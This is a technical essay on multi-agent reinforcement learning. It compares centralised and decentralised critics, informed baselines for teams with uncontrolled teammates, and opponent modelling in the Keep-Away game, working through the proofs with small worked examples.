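A centralised critic can learn that the pair $(u_1, u_1)$ is worth 11, but this knowledge does not change the direction in which the actors move on average. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved this for teams with a common reward in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which brings together results they had published in 2021 and 2022.

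Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the histories of all the agents and $\mathbf{a}$ their joint action. The centralised critic's value is $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ and the decentralised critic's value is $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. Lemma 1 relates them:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\,\right].$$

The right-hand side is the centralised value averaged over what the other agents may have seen and done, given what agent $i$ saw and did. The proof holds everyone's policies fixed and starts from the equations that define the two values. With a prime for the next step, they are

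$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = R(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}') \mid \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}\,\right],$$

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = R_i(h_i, a_i) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q_i(h_i', a_i') \mid h_i, a_i\,\right].$$

Here $R$ is the expected reward given everyone's histories and actions, and $R_i$ is the expected reward given only agent $i$'s.

1. Each equation has exactly one solution. If two different functions go into the right-hand side, the results differ by at most $\gamma$ times as much as the functions did. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, two different functions cannot both come out unchanged.
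2. Write $F(h_i, a_i)$ for the average $\mathbb{E}[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i]$, and average both sides of the first equation in the same way. The left side becomes $F(h_i, a_i)$, and the reward term becomes $R_i(h_i, a_i)$.
3. The future term is an average over everything that may happen next. It can be computed in two stages, first over the other agents' next histories and actions for each next history and action of agent $i$, and then over agent $i$'s own. The first stage gives $F(h_i', a_i')$, so $F(h_i, a_i) = R_i(h_i, a_i) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[F(h_i', a_i') \mid h_i, a_i]$.
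4. This is the second equation with $F$ in place of $Q_i$. As that equation has only one solution, $F$ equals $Q_i$.

Theorem 1 follows in two lines. The policy gradient with a centralised critic is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{E}[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\,]\; \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\right]$$

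$$= \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q_i(h_i, a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\,\right],$$

which is the policy gradient with a decentralised critic. The factor $\nabla \log \pi_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action, so it is constant within the inner average and can stay outside it.

When an actor cannot react to its partner's action, training has to average over that action. A decentralised critic does this while learning its values, whereas with a centralised critic the averaging happens in the policy updates. Neither critic needs to query the partner's policy, because the partner's actions appear in the data as often as its policy produces them and are therefore already weighted correctly.

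In the Climb Game under uniform play, each of the nine pairs occurs with probability 1/9. The centralised critic's values for agent 1 therefore give the gradient

$$-\frac{19}{9}\nabla \log \pi_1(u_1) - \frac{23}{9}\nabla \log \pi_1(u_2) + \frac{11}{9}\nabla \log \pi_1(u_3).$$

A decentralised critic gives the same expression, since each action has probability 1/3 and the values are $-19/3$, $-23/3$ and $11/3$. The centralised critic's table includes the 11, but the −30 next to it outweighs it in the sum.

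Lyu and colleagues ran each method 50 times, and the agents settled on $u_3$ with both kinds of critic. A single controller that chose both actions always found the best outcome, because it can raise the probability of the pair $(u_1, u_1)$ directly, while each separate actor can only raise the probability of its own action.

$(u_3, u_3)$ is not an equilibrium, since agent 2 could raise the reward from 5 to 6 by switching to $u_2$. But switching brings a reward of −30 whenever agent 1 plays $u_1$. If agent 1 plays $u_1$ and $u_2$ equally often, agent 2 prefers $u_2$ only once agent 1 plays each less than 4% of the time. By then agent 2 may hardly ever try $u_2$, and a policy gradient changes rarely chosen actions very slowly. Longer training or more exploration can help the agents get past this point. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis,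 Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the actor-critic method A2C scored 175 over 25 rounds of the game, or 7 per round, with both independent and centralised critics. The tie is little evidence on whether seeing other agents' actions helps, because the centralised critic took only the state as input, and in this game the state never changes. The result does show that agents can get from 5 to 7 without reaching 11.

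### Where the noise goes

Two estimates with the same average can still differ in how much they vary from one sample to the next. Theorem 2 of Lyu and colleagues shows that the centralised critic's gradient varies at least as much as the decentralised critic's. For a single policy parameter, the difference between the two variances is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathrm{Var}\left(Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\right)\, \left(\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\right)^2\,\right].$$

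The derivation subtracts the average square of one estimate from that of the other. Their means are equal and cancel, which leaves the average of $Q^2$ minus the square of the average $Q$. This is a variance, so it can't be negative, and it is zero if the other agents' histories and actions make no difference to the value.

The Morning Game illustrates the part of this variance that comes from other agents' actions. In this game, two agents make breakfast together. Agent 1 picks the food and agent 2 picks the drink.

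| | Agent 1 picks pickles | Agent 1 picks cereal |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 picks vodka** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 2 picks milk** | 0 | 3 |

If agent 2 picks each drink half the time, an accurate decentralised critic always values cereal at 1.5 and pickles at 0.5. A centralised critic values cereal at 0 and pickles at 1 when agent 2 pours vodka, and at 3 and 0 when it pours the other drink. Agent 1 learns to pick cereal with either critic, but with the centralised critic some updates use a value of 0 for cereal because agent 2 poured vodka.

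While the critics are still learning, the decentralised critic faces more noise. The centralised critic can learn each of the four rewards from a few samples, since the same pair always brings the same reward. The decentralised critic receives 3 on some mornings and 0 on others for the same cereal, so it needs many mornings to learn the average of 1.5. A centralised critic therefore does reduce noise in learning the values, as the usual intuition suggests, but under the theorem's assumptions it does not reduce noise when using those values to update the policies.

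The others' observations add variance too. In the Guess Game, each of two agents sees a random bit and tries to guess the bit its partner saw. The team receives 10 if both guesses are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. If the partner guesses evenly, a decentralised critic gives every action a value of 0, because nothing the agent saw helps it guess. A centralised critic receives both bits and both guesses, so its value is 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The variance is

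$$\tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 10^2 + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot (-10)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0^2 = 50.$$

None of this variance is useful to the actor, because it cannot see its partner's bit. Lyu and colleagues' claim that the decentralised value is 0 for all policies is slightly too general. If the partner always guessed 0, an agent that saw a 0 would know its partner was right and could expect a reward of 5, whatever it guessed itself.

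Theorem 2 concerns updates that multiply $\nabla \log \pi_i$ by the critic's $Q$ value. Lyu and colleagues note that most programs instead train a critic $V$ that takes only histories as input, and weight the update by $r + \gamma V(\text{next history}) - V(\text{history})$. The reward $r$ already depends on the partner's action, whichever critic the agent has. In the Morning Game the two updates would be identical, since there is no history that could make the critics' values differ. Theorem 2 therefore does not show which critic is noisier in such programs, and McAlinden and colleagues found that seeing teammates' histories can reduce the variance.

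### Outdated critics, opposed rewards and old data

The proofs assume that both critics are accurate, which Lyu and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. The assumption matters most when another agent changes its policy. In the pricing example, the rival went from pricing high nine days in ten to two days in ten, which made the low price the better choice for firm 1. A decentralised critic keeps the old average profits, 9.2 for a high price and 7.7 for a low one, until it has seen enough new days to correct them. The centralised critic's four profits remain correct, and the rival's new prices enter the policy updates at once, so firm 1 starts to favour the low price sooner. Not seeing the rival's price therefore delays firm 1's response, but the two critics agree again once the decentralised one has caught up.

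A narrower critic can also do better when critics make errors. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a fully centralised critic with one that takes only the relevant agents as input, and derives the difference in variance when the critics are inaccurate. The difference depends on each critic's bias and noise, and irrelevant agents add noise to the centralised estimate.

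Lyu and colleagues prove their theorems for a shared reward, but the four steps of their averaging argument still hold if agent $i$'s own reward replaces the team's in both equations. The comparison is then between two critics of the same agent's return, with the other agents' policies fixed. An earlier version of the Guess Game, in Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, has separate rewards, with each agent receiving $r$ if its own guess is right and $-r$ if it is wrong. The decentralised value is again 0, and the centralised value has a variance of $r^2$.

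The reason to expect learning to settle does not carry over to rivals. When teammates share a reward, small enough steps by each of them raise the same expected return. Rivals try to raise different returns, and every step by one can undo the other's progress, as in repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors. The two critics still produce the same next step on average, but repeating such steps need not lead to stable policies. Either critic is also harder to keep accurate when a rival keeps changing its policy.

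An agent can use a centralised critic against a rival without the additional variance by averaging over the rival's possible actions instead of using the one it took. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes this for self-play, in which an algorithm plays against itself. In the Morning Game, the agent would weight the values 3 and 0 by their probabilities, 1/2 each, and add the results to get exactly 1.5. The calculation needs the rival's action probabilities, which are available in self-play because one learner controls both sides. A learner that faces a hidden policy would have to estimate them.

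The argument also fails for replayed data, because Lemma 1 weights the partner's actions by their frequencies under its current policy, while a replay buffer contains the frequencies of its old ones. Suppose firm 1's buffer comes entirely from the period when the rival priced high nine days in ten. A decentralised critic trained on this buffer learns values of 9.2 and 7.7, which favour the high price even though the rival has changed its policy. A centralised critic learns the correct four profits from the same buffer. But if the policy update pairs those profits with the rival's recorded prices, it averages them with the old frequencies and also gets 9.2 and 7.7.

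Firm 1 can correct this by weighting each record by how much more or less likely the action is now than when the record was made. Days with a high rival price get a weight of $0.2/0.9$, about 0.22, and days with a low one get $0.8/0.1 = 8$. The average profit from a high price, which earns 10 if the rival prices high and 2 if it prices low, becomes

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.2}{0.9} \times 10 + 0.1 \times 8 \times 2 = 3.6,$$

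which is right for the rival's present behaviour. *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025) uses ratios of this kind when it trains a team's critic on replayed episodes, and caps them at 1 because large weights make the estimate unstable. To compute the ratios, a learner needs the probability of each action under both the old and the current policies. Seeing the rival's past prices tells firm 1 which records to reweight, but the weights depend on a policy it cannot query.

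MADDPG learns from a replay buffer and uses deterministic policies, so Theorem 1 does not apply to its large advantage over independent DDPG in the communication task. When on-policy methods do better with a centralised critic, the theorem does rule out one explanation, that the critic points the actors towards better cooperation.

### Critics that receive only the state

Many centralised critics take the true state of the environment as input instead of the agents' histories. The state is usually much shorter than a list of everything the agents have observed, so its value is easier to learn. But Lyu and colleagues use a game called Dec-Tiger to show that the state is the wrong input for judging a policy that has to act on its history.

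Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. Both can listen, which costs the team 2 and gives each agent a hint that is correct 85% of the time. The team receives 20 if both open the treasure door, −50 if both open the tiger's and −100 if they open different doors, and then the game ends. Suppose both agents listen twice and then open the door that sounds safer, choosing at random if the hints conflict. Opening the doors this way brings −12.175 on average, because the agents often disagree. Without discounting, the value at the start is therefore

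$$-2 - 2 - 12.175 = -16.175.$$

A critic with only the state as input gets −18.175. The state is the tiger's position, which stays the same throughout, so it doesn't show whether the agents have listened zero, one or two times. The agents spend three steps in this state and listen in two of them, so in the critic's equation every round of listening has a two-thirds chance of leading to another. This would give an average of three rounds instead of two, which lowers the expected return by 2.

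The error can be much larger. Once both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, they can be almost certain where it is. Listening once more and then opening the right-hand door would be worth about 18. (Lyu and colleagues give 19.93, which leaves out the penalty for listening.) The state-based critic still gives −18.175, because it assigns the same value to informed and uninformed agents. Theorem 4 shows that such errors can bias the policy gradient, and more data does not remove the bias.

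A critic $Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a})$ that takes both the histories and the state corrects this. Its value averages out to the correct history value, so the expected gradient is right again, but the variance is higher because the state adds further information that the actor does not have. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a barista who has to serve coffee or tea without knowing which the customer prefers, for a reward of 1 if the choice is right and −1 if it is wrong. If both preferences are equally likely, serving tea is worth 0 given what the barista knows. A critic that also receives the preference outputs 1 or −1, with a variance of 1. In theory, the decentralised critic has the least noisy gradient and the critic with histories and state has the noisiest.

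### What the benchmarks found

In most of the tasks Lyu and colleagues tested, with 20 runs per method, history-based critics performed about the same whether centralised or decentralised. The tasks included pushing boxes, chasing prey and small StarCraft battles. Where the two differed, the centralised critic was usually less stable. In a task where two agents must catch a moving target together, it fell behind the decentralised critic as the grid grew from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12 cells, which increases the number of histories the partner might have.

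In Dec-Tiger, agents with a centralised critic stopped listening and opened an agreed door straight away. The average reward for this is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 20 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-50) = -15$, slightly more than for listening twice as in the example above, so it is understandable that they got stuck there. Agents with decentralised critics did better. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. If both policies keep shifting, the agents rarely listen for several steps and then open the same door, so they never learn how much reward that would bring.

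In another task, two agents could push a heavy box to a near target for a reward of 10 or to a far one for 100. As in the Climb Game, either agent could spoil the better plan by not taking part. Agents with either kind of history-based critic chose the near target, while those with the biased, state-only critic reached the far one. Bias can evidently help agents escape a suboptimal solution as well as lead them into one, though nothing in the theory makes this likely.

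State-only critics also did best in most of the StarCraft scenarios. Units see everything within a certain range, and what lies beyond it rarely affects what they should do next, so an agent's history adds little to its latest observation and the bias is small. This fits the earlier COMA experiments, in which adding the state to the critic brought most of the improvement in the marine battles. A critic that scores well in such battles may therefore still fail where agents have to gather and remember information.

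For an unfamiliar task, Lyu and colleagues recommend the critic that uses both histories and state. It has the noisiest gradient in theory, but it was often easier to train and clearly outperformed the alternatives in a predator-prey task. It also requires the most information, because it uses every agent's history and the true state, and obtaining these usually requires a simulator. When centralised training is impractical or impossible, they recommend a decentralised critic by default.

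## Unfamiliar teammates: when seeing them makes the learning signal less noisy

Lyu and colleagues proved that a critic makes policy updates noisier when it takes other agents' histories and actions as input. McAlinden and colleagues recommend almost the opposite for teams in which the learner doesn't control some members. In their experiments, a critic that received the uncontrolled teammates' histories during training did as well as one without them, and often better. Both results hold because they concern different ways of using a critic.

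### Teams that mix trained and untrained agents

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the problem using the example of a warehouse where robots from two companies lift boxes together. One company trains its own robots, the controlled agents, and the other company's robots are the uncontrolled teammates.

Training a single agent for such teams and copying it is not enough, as a small game shows. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one chooses 1. Uncontrolled agents choose 1 a third of the time. A team with one controlled agent wins 4/9 of its games whatever that agent does, so the agent has nothing to learn. With two controlled agents, the team still wins at most 4/9 of its games if both use the same policy, but it wins 2/3 if one always chooses 1 and the other always chooses 0.

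McAlinden and colleagues built on two existing algorithms. In POAM, from the 2024 paper, each agent uses its own history to form a compact description of its teammates, and learns to do this by predicting their observations and actions. MAT, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) presented in *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, uses one transformer to choose the actions of all the controlled agents, one after another. MAT's critic takes all of these agents' histories as input, and the 2025 paper gave POAM the same kind of critic. McAlinden and colleagues added the uncontrolled teammates' histories, which neither critic had received before.

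### One return, two baselines

Both algorithms train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy actor-critic method that limits how far one update can move the policy. PPO weights each update by an estimated advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the policy's average. The two estimators are

$$\hat{A}_{\text{controlled}} = \hat{Q} - V(h^c), \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{joint}} = \hat{Q} - V(h^c, h^u).$$

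Here $h^c$ denotes the controlled agents' histories and $h^u$ the uncontrolled teammates' histories. The return estimate $\hat{Q}$ is based on what happened after the action, and the critic's value $V$ is the baseline.

Suppose an agent picks two actions equally often, and is equally likely to have a good or a bad teammate. The actions return 10 and 12 with the good teammate, and 1 and 3 with the bad one. A baseline that doesn't depend on the teammate is the average of all four returns, 6.5. The better action then gets an advantage of $12 - 6.5 = 5.5$ with the good teammate and $3 - 6.5 = -3.5$ with the bad one. The average of these advantages is 1, which is correct, but their variance is 20.25. A baseline that depends on the teammate is 11 with the good one and 2 with the bad one, so the better action gets an advantage of 1 in both cases.

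The blind baseline also gives some advantages the wrong sign. It discourages the better action whenever the teammate is bad, and encourages the worse one, with an advantage of $10 - 6.5 = 3.5$, whenever the teammate is good. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied the same effect in a single agent that trains on many versions of an environment. They gave the critic, but not the policy, an index number for the current version. Across 16 video games with generated levels, this raised the average score on unseen levels by 40.8%.

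Both baselines leave the average update unchanged. The controlled agents choose their action $a$ from $h^c$ alone, so once $h^c$ is known, the action carries no further information about $h^u$. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(h^c, h^u) \mid h^c, a\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[V(h^c, h^u) \mid h^c\right] = V(h^c),$$

and both estimators subtract the same amount on average. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, state the general condition: the baseline's expected value must not depend on the agent's own action. A baseline that included the teammate's reaction to the action could violate it. For single agents, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that a critic can use any additional signal about the state without biasing the policy gradient.

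### Why the earlier theorem points the other way

Theorem 2 of Lyu and colleagues multiplies the gradient by the critic's exact action value, with no sampled return and no baseline. The example gives the following weights for the better action:

| Weight on the update | Good teammate | Bad teammate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action value from a blind critic | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Action value from an informed critic | 12 | 3 | 20.25 |
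| Return minus a blind baseline | 5.5 | −3.5 | 20.25 |
| Return minus an informed baseline | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A critic that doesn't see the teammates gives a less noisy learning signal when its output replaces the return, because it has already averaged over them. But if the critic only supplies a baseline, the sampled return of 12 or 3 includes the teammate's effect, and only a baseline that sees the teammate can subtract it.

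A blind learner could in principle avoid the noise by using critics for both terms, since $7.5 - 6.5 = 1$ with either teammate. But errors in its estimate of each action's value can then bias the update. With complete sampled returns, an inaccurate baseline adds noise but not bias.

### When the informed baseline helps

McAlinden and colleagues derive the difference in variance for a given history $h^c$ and action $a$. If the informed critic is exact, it is

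$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat{A}_{\text{controlled}}] - \mathrm{Var}[\hat{A}_{\text{joint}}] = \left(\mathrm{Var}[\hat{Q}^{(1)}] - \mathrm{Var}[\hat{Q}^{(2)}]\right) + \left(\mathrm{Var}[Q] - \mathrm{Var}[Q - V]\right).$$

$\hat{Q}^{(1)}$ and $\hat{Q}^{(2)}$ are the return estimates of the two methods. They are identical if both use the complete sampled return, and the first bracket is then zero. In the second bracket, $Q$ is the action's value and $V$ the informed baseline, and both vary with the teammates' histories. The bracket measures how much of the variation in $Q$ the baseline cancels. Since $\mathrm{Var}[Q - V] = \mathrm{Var}[Q] + \mathrm{Var}[V] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[Q, V]$, it equals $2\,\mathrm{Cov}[Q, V] - \mathrm{Var}[V]$. This is positive when

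$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_V}{2\sigma_Q},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation of $Q$ and $V$, and $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_V$ are their standard deviations. The baseline has to rise and fall with the action's value, and it must not vary too much more than that value does. In the example, $\rho$ is 1 and both standard deviations are 4.5, so the condition is $1 > 0.5$.

The condition can fail for rare actions, as McAlinden and colleagues show with a coordination game. Two controlled and four uncontrolled agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if all six match. In half the episodes the uncontrolled agents choose 0 with probability 0.9, and in the other half they choose 1 with probability 0.75. Agents observe only their own past actions. The controlled pair plays (0, 0) with probability 0.8 and (1, 1) otherwise.

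If the critic can infer the teammates' habit from the histories, its baseline for one round is 0.525 with teammates who favour 0 and 0.066 with the others, compared with 0.296 for a blind baseline. For the action (0, 0), the informed baseline reduces the variance from 0.221 to 0.124. If the pair plays (0, 0) only 20% of the time, however, the informed baseline raises the variance for that action from 0.221 to 0.265, because the action now does well with the teammates with whom the policy usually does badly. (McAlinden and colleagues give 0.281, but the terms in their own sum add up to 0.265.)

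McAlinden and colleagues conjecture that the informed baseline still reduces the variance on average over the actions that the policy takes. This is easy to prove if both methods use the same sampled returns and the critics are exact. The average of $Q$ over the agent's own actions is $V$, so the average reduction is

$$2\,\mathrm{Cov}[V, V] - \mathrm{Var}[V] = \mathrm{Var}[V],$$

which cannot be negative. In the 80:20 game it is 0.053, although the variance for the rarer action (1, 1) goes up by 0.125.

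A less noisy advantage can still produce a noisier policy gradient. The factor $\nabla \log \pi$ is larger for rare actions, so it amplifies the noise in their advantages more. If one parameter shifts probability between the two pairs, the variance of the gradient in the 80:20 game rises from 0.0258 with the blind baseline to 0.0387 with the informed one. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that more information about the other agents never raises the lowest variance a baseline can achieve, but the value $V$ may not be the baseline that achieves it. The best baseline gives more weight to actions with a larger $\nabla \log \pi$, and would reduce the variance to 0.0235 in this game.

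The informed baseline helps much more over several rounds, because the teammates keep the same habit for the whole episode. With ten rounds left and complete sampled returns, the blind baseline leaves a variance of 7.2 for (0, 0) and 5.1 for (1, 1). The informed baseline reduces these to 1.5 and 1.7, and the variance of the gradient falls from 0.89 to 0.26. The benefit therefore depends mostly on how much a teammate affects future rewards.

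### Results with unfamiliar teammates

McAlinden and colleagues tested both critics with MAT and POAM in three games. Both critics used generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which blends estimates that rely on the critic after one step with estimates that use sampled rewards over more steps.

In the coordination game, the best policy is always to play (0, 0). Agents with the joint critic settled on a nearly deterministic policy much sooner under both algorithms.

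In Stag Hunt, agents move on a grid. One agent can catch a hare alone, but a stag brings more reward and requires at least two adjacent agents to act at the same moment. The team is penalised for a failed attempt on a stag, so an agent has to judge whether its partner will join in. The joint critic learned faster under both algorithms. After training with MAT, the average return with the joint critic was higher for all four types of teammate, by 0.50, 0.38, 0.27 and 0.20. The 0.20 difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.43$).

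In the third game, eight StarCraft marines fight nine controlled by the game. With POAM, the joint critic's average return was higher for all five types of teammate, by 0.54 to 1.00, and every difference was significant. With MAT, no difference was significant. The significance tests used every pairing of a trained team with a set of teammates, and many pairings share a trained team, so the $p$-values probably overstate the certainty.

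These results support the practical recommendation better than the explanation, because McAlinden and colleagues compared returns and learning speed but not gradient noise. A joint critic may also help because its values are easier to learn, as in the Morning Game. Ebi and colleagues make the same point about additional signals in general, and add that some are much more useful than others.

### Averaging over future actions

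An informed baseline does not remove the noise from actions that other agents have not yet chosen. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) addresses this noise with an estimator called Q-boosting. The paper's example is matching pennies, in which player 1 chooses heads or tails and player 2 then chooses without knowing player 1's choice. Player 1 gets 1 if the choices match and −1 otherwise.

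If player 2 is equally likely to choose heads or tails, both choices are worth 0 to player 1 on average. But when GAE uses the rewards through to the end of the game, its advantage estimate for heads is 1 or −1, depending on player 2's choice. This estimate has a variance of 1 even if the critic's state values are exact.

Q-boosting uses a critic of action values. Its estimate at step $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t) + \sum_{k \ge 0} (\lambda\gamma)^k\, \delta_{t+k},$$

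$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_{t+1})\, Q(s_{t+1}, a') - Q(s_t, a_t).$$

$V(s_t)$ is the average of the action values under the current policy, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later steps. Each $\delta$ corrects the critic by comparing its value for the action taken with the reward plus the average action value at the next step. If the critic is exact, every $\delta$ is 0 and so is the advantage of heads. Even with an inexact critic, the gradient is correct on average if $\lambda = 1$ and the data come from the current policies.

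PPO with this estimator is called VRPO. In three medium-sized games, VRPO reduced exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to its best reply, by more than 15% compared with tuned alternatives. It also beat the previous best program at the card game Dou Dizhu. VRPO needed about 5% more computation in the medium-sized games.

VRPO needs access to the next player's policy (level 1 on the four-level scale), while the joint baseline needs only records of what the teammates observed and did (level 2). Estimating a hidden policy can bias the result. If player 1 believed that player 2 chose heads 60% of the time, it would value heads at $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ and tails at −0.2, when both are worth 0. More rounds would correct this error only if they improved the estimate of player 2's policy.

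### Training without the teammates' histories

If the teammates' histories are unavailable even in training, the learner can still use the blind baseline. The average update is the same, but the learner needs more data. In the two-teammate example, the standard deviation is 4.5 for a true advantage of 1, and the learner has to average 81 independent samples to bring it down to 0.5. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a simple one-step model, a policy eventually settles on the best action with either baseline if that action is the same in every version of the environment. But real training budgets are limited, and in games with several stable outcomes, the noise may also affect which one the agents reach.

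The loss is smaller if the controlled agents can infer from their own histories who they are playing with. If the agent's history makes it 90% likely that the teammate is good, the blind baseline rises to 10.1 and the variance for the better action falls from 20.25 to 7.29. The critic needs memory to use this history, but memory would not help in the coordination game, where agents observe only their own actions.

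When teammates' observations and actions are hidden, algorithms such as POAM lose training data as well as a baseline. POAM needs those observations and actions to train its predictions, and it also trains its critic on the uncontrolled agents' experience. In the 2024 experiments, leaving that experience out clearly slowed learning. Removing the predictions lowered final returns in three of five tasks and left them about the same in the other two.

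Partial records can recover some of the loss. In the coordination game, the teammates' histories contain nothing beyond their actions, so a log of actions (level 3) would be enough for the informed baseline. An index like Liu and colleagues' might require even less data. A company that knows which partner's robots took part in each training episode could give the critic that label without seeing anything the robots observed or did. The label would work best if each partner behaved consistently and appeared often enough for the critic to learn what to expect from it.

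## The Keep-Away experiment: predicting an opponent's actions when its policy is hidden

MADDPG's learned copies of hidden policies need the other agents' observations as input, which a competitor has no reason to share. In 2020, Davies and colleagues proposed LeMOL (Learning to Model Opponent Learning), which uses the learner's own observations instead. It predicts the opponent's next action from the learner's record of the game, including the opponent's past actions, so all the learner needs to see of the opponent is its executed actions (level 3 on the four-level scale). Either pricing firm could use the method if both posted their prices in the window.

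### Tracking an opponent that learns

Most earlier opponent models assumed that the opponent kept one policy or switched between a few fixed ones. Davies and colleagues wanted to predict an opponent that keeps learning. They thought that learning changes behaviour in a regular way that a network can detect.

LeMOL assumes that the opponent updates its policy once, after each episode (one complete game). Within an episode, the opponent's actions vary only with the situation and with chance, and its learning appears as differences between episodes. LeMOL handles these two kinds of variation separately, using recurrent networks (LSTMs), which process a sequence step by step and keep a running summary.

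1. When episode $k$ ends, one network processes it forwards and backwards and condenses it into a summary $e_k$. The input for each step is the learner's observation, action and reward, the opponent's action, and a signal that marks the end of the game.
2. A second network uses this summary to update its description of the opponent, $h_k = f(e_k, h_{k-1})$. The description should reflect how far the opponent's learning has progressed.
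3. During the next episode, a third network condenses the learner's observations so far into $u$. It starts afresh in every episode.
4. A prediction function $\rho$ takes $u$ and the latest description $h$, and gives a probability for each action the opponent might take. LeMOL keeps only the likeliest one:

$$\hat{a}_{-i} = \arg\max_{a}\; \rho(a \mid u, h).$$

Training adjusts the networks to assign higher probability to the actions the opponent took, so the method requires a record of those actions.

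To learn the update rule $f$, the predictor also needs examples of whole learning processes. These come from several complete runs in which the learner and its opponent train against each other until both settle down. Firm 1 would have to watch rivals learn to set prices from scratch in several towns. If they typically began with random prices, then learned to undercut and finally raised their prices again, the predictor could recognise the undercutting stage in the next town and predict the rise.

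### Where the prediction enters

Decentralised LeMOL, whose critic is $Q(o_i, a_i, a_{-i})$, uses predicted actions in three places. Only one of these corresponds to a query that MADDPG makes.

| Where it uses an opponent action | MADDPG | Decentralised LeMOL |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's target | The next action, from the opponent's target policy | The predicted next action |
| The policy's training objective | The recorded action | The action predicted for the recorded situation |
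| The policy's input | None | The predicted current action |

With a bar for target networks, the critic's target is

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, \bar{Q}(o_i', a_i', \hat{a}_{-i}'), \qquad a_i' \sim \bar{\pi}_i(o_i', \hat{a}_{-i}').$$

The predictor supplies the term that MADDPG needs but cannot compute when policies are hidden. When firm 1 draws an old day from its buffer, it uses the predictor to estimate what the rival would charge on the following day, given the rival's present stage of learning.

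LeMOL trains the policy to maximise $Q(o_i, a_i, \hat{a}_{-i})$, where $a_i$ comes from the policy $\pi_i(o_i, \hat{a}_{-i})$ and $\hat{a}_{-i}$ is a fresh prediction of the opponent's action. This prediction reflects the opponent's current behaviour, unlike the recorded action that MADDPG uses, provided the predictor receives the latest description $h$. The printed formula takes $h$ from the buffer, which would make the prediction reflect old behaviour, but the explanation makes clear that Davies and colleagues mean the opponent's present state of learning.

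The prediction is also an input to the policy, so the agent still needs its predictor after training. Davies and colleagues expect this input to make policy updates less noisy. With a prediction of the opponent's action, the policy can learn a separate response to each action instead of averaging over all of them.

### A defender against an attacker that learns

In Keep-Away, an attacker tries to reach one of two landmarks and a defender tries to stop it. Only the attacker knows which landmark is the goal. LeMOL controlled the defender, while the attacker learned with MADDPG.

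Each method had 15 training runs of 61,024 episodes, the first 1,024 of them for exploration. Each episode lasted 25 steps, and the agents updated their policies once per episode. The replay buffer held a million steps, or 40,000 episodes, so by the end of a run it contained actions from up to 40,000 successive versions of the attacker's policy.

Davies and colleagues compared the full method with standard MADDPG and with four variants:

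| Variant | How it differs from full LeMOL |
|---|---|
| Ablated | It does not track the opponent's learning from one episode to the next |
| Untrained predictor | The predictor has the same structure but never learns |
| Perfect prediction | The attacker passes its actual action to the defender |
| MADDPG-OM | The critic uses predictions, but the policy does not receive them as input |

The full predictor was more accurate and more stable than the ablated one, so tracking the attacker's learning across episodes helped. When the critic also received the attacker's observations, LeMOL defended better than MADDPG. The decentralised version performed about as well as centralised MADDPG, but its performance was poor and unstable with an untrained predictor.

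The paper is a two-page student abstract with an appendix, and it reports these results only as curves showing the mean and one standard deviation, so results described as "similar" could differ modestly in either direction. The comparison also lacks an independent DDPG defender that ignores the attacker. Davies and colleagues write that LeMOL with an untrained predictor falls back to such a single-agent approach, but this is doubtful because an agent that ignores its opponent learns the average value of its own actions, whereas this defender used arbitrary predictions to compute its targets and choose its moves. Its failure shows that bad predictions are harmful, but not how much good predictions improve on plain independent learning.

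The perfect-prediction variant is also an unusual benchmark. It appears only among the centralised methods, and it tells the defender what the attacker is about to do, even when that depends on chance or on the hidden goal. A player with that information would win every round of Rock-Paper-Scissors, a result that no predictor working from past play could match.

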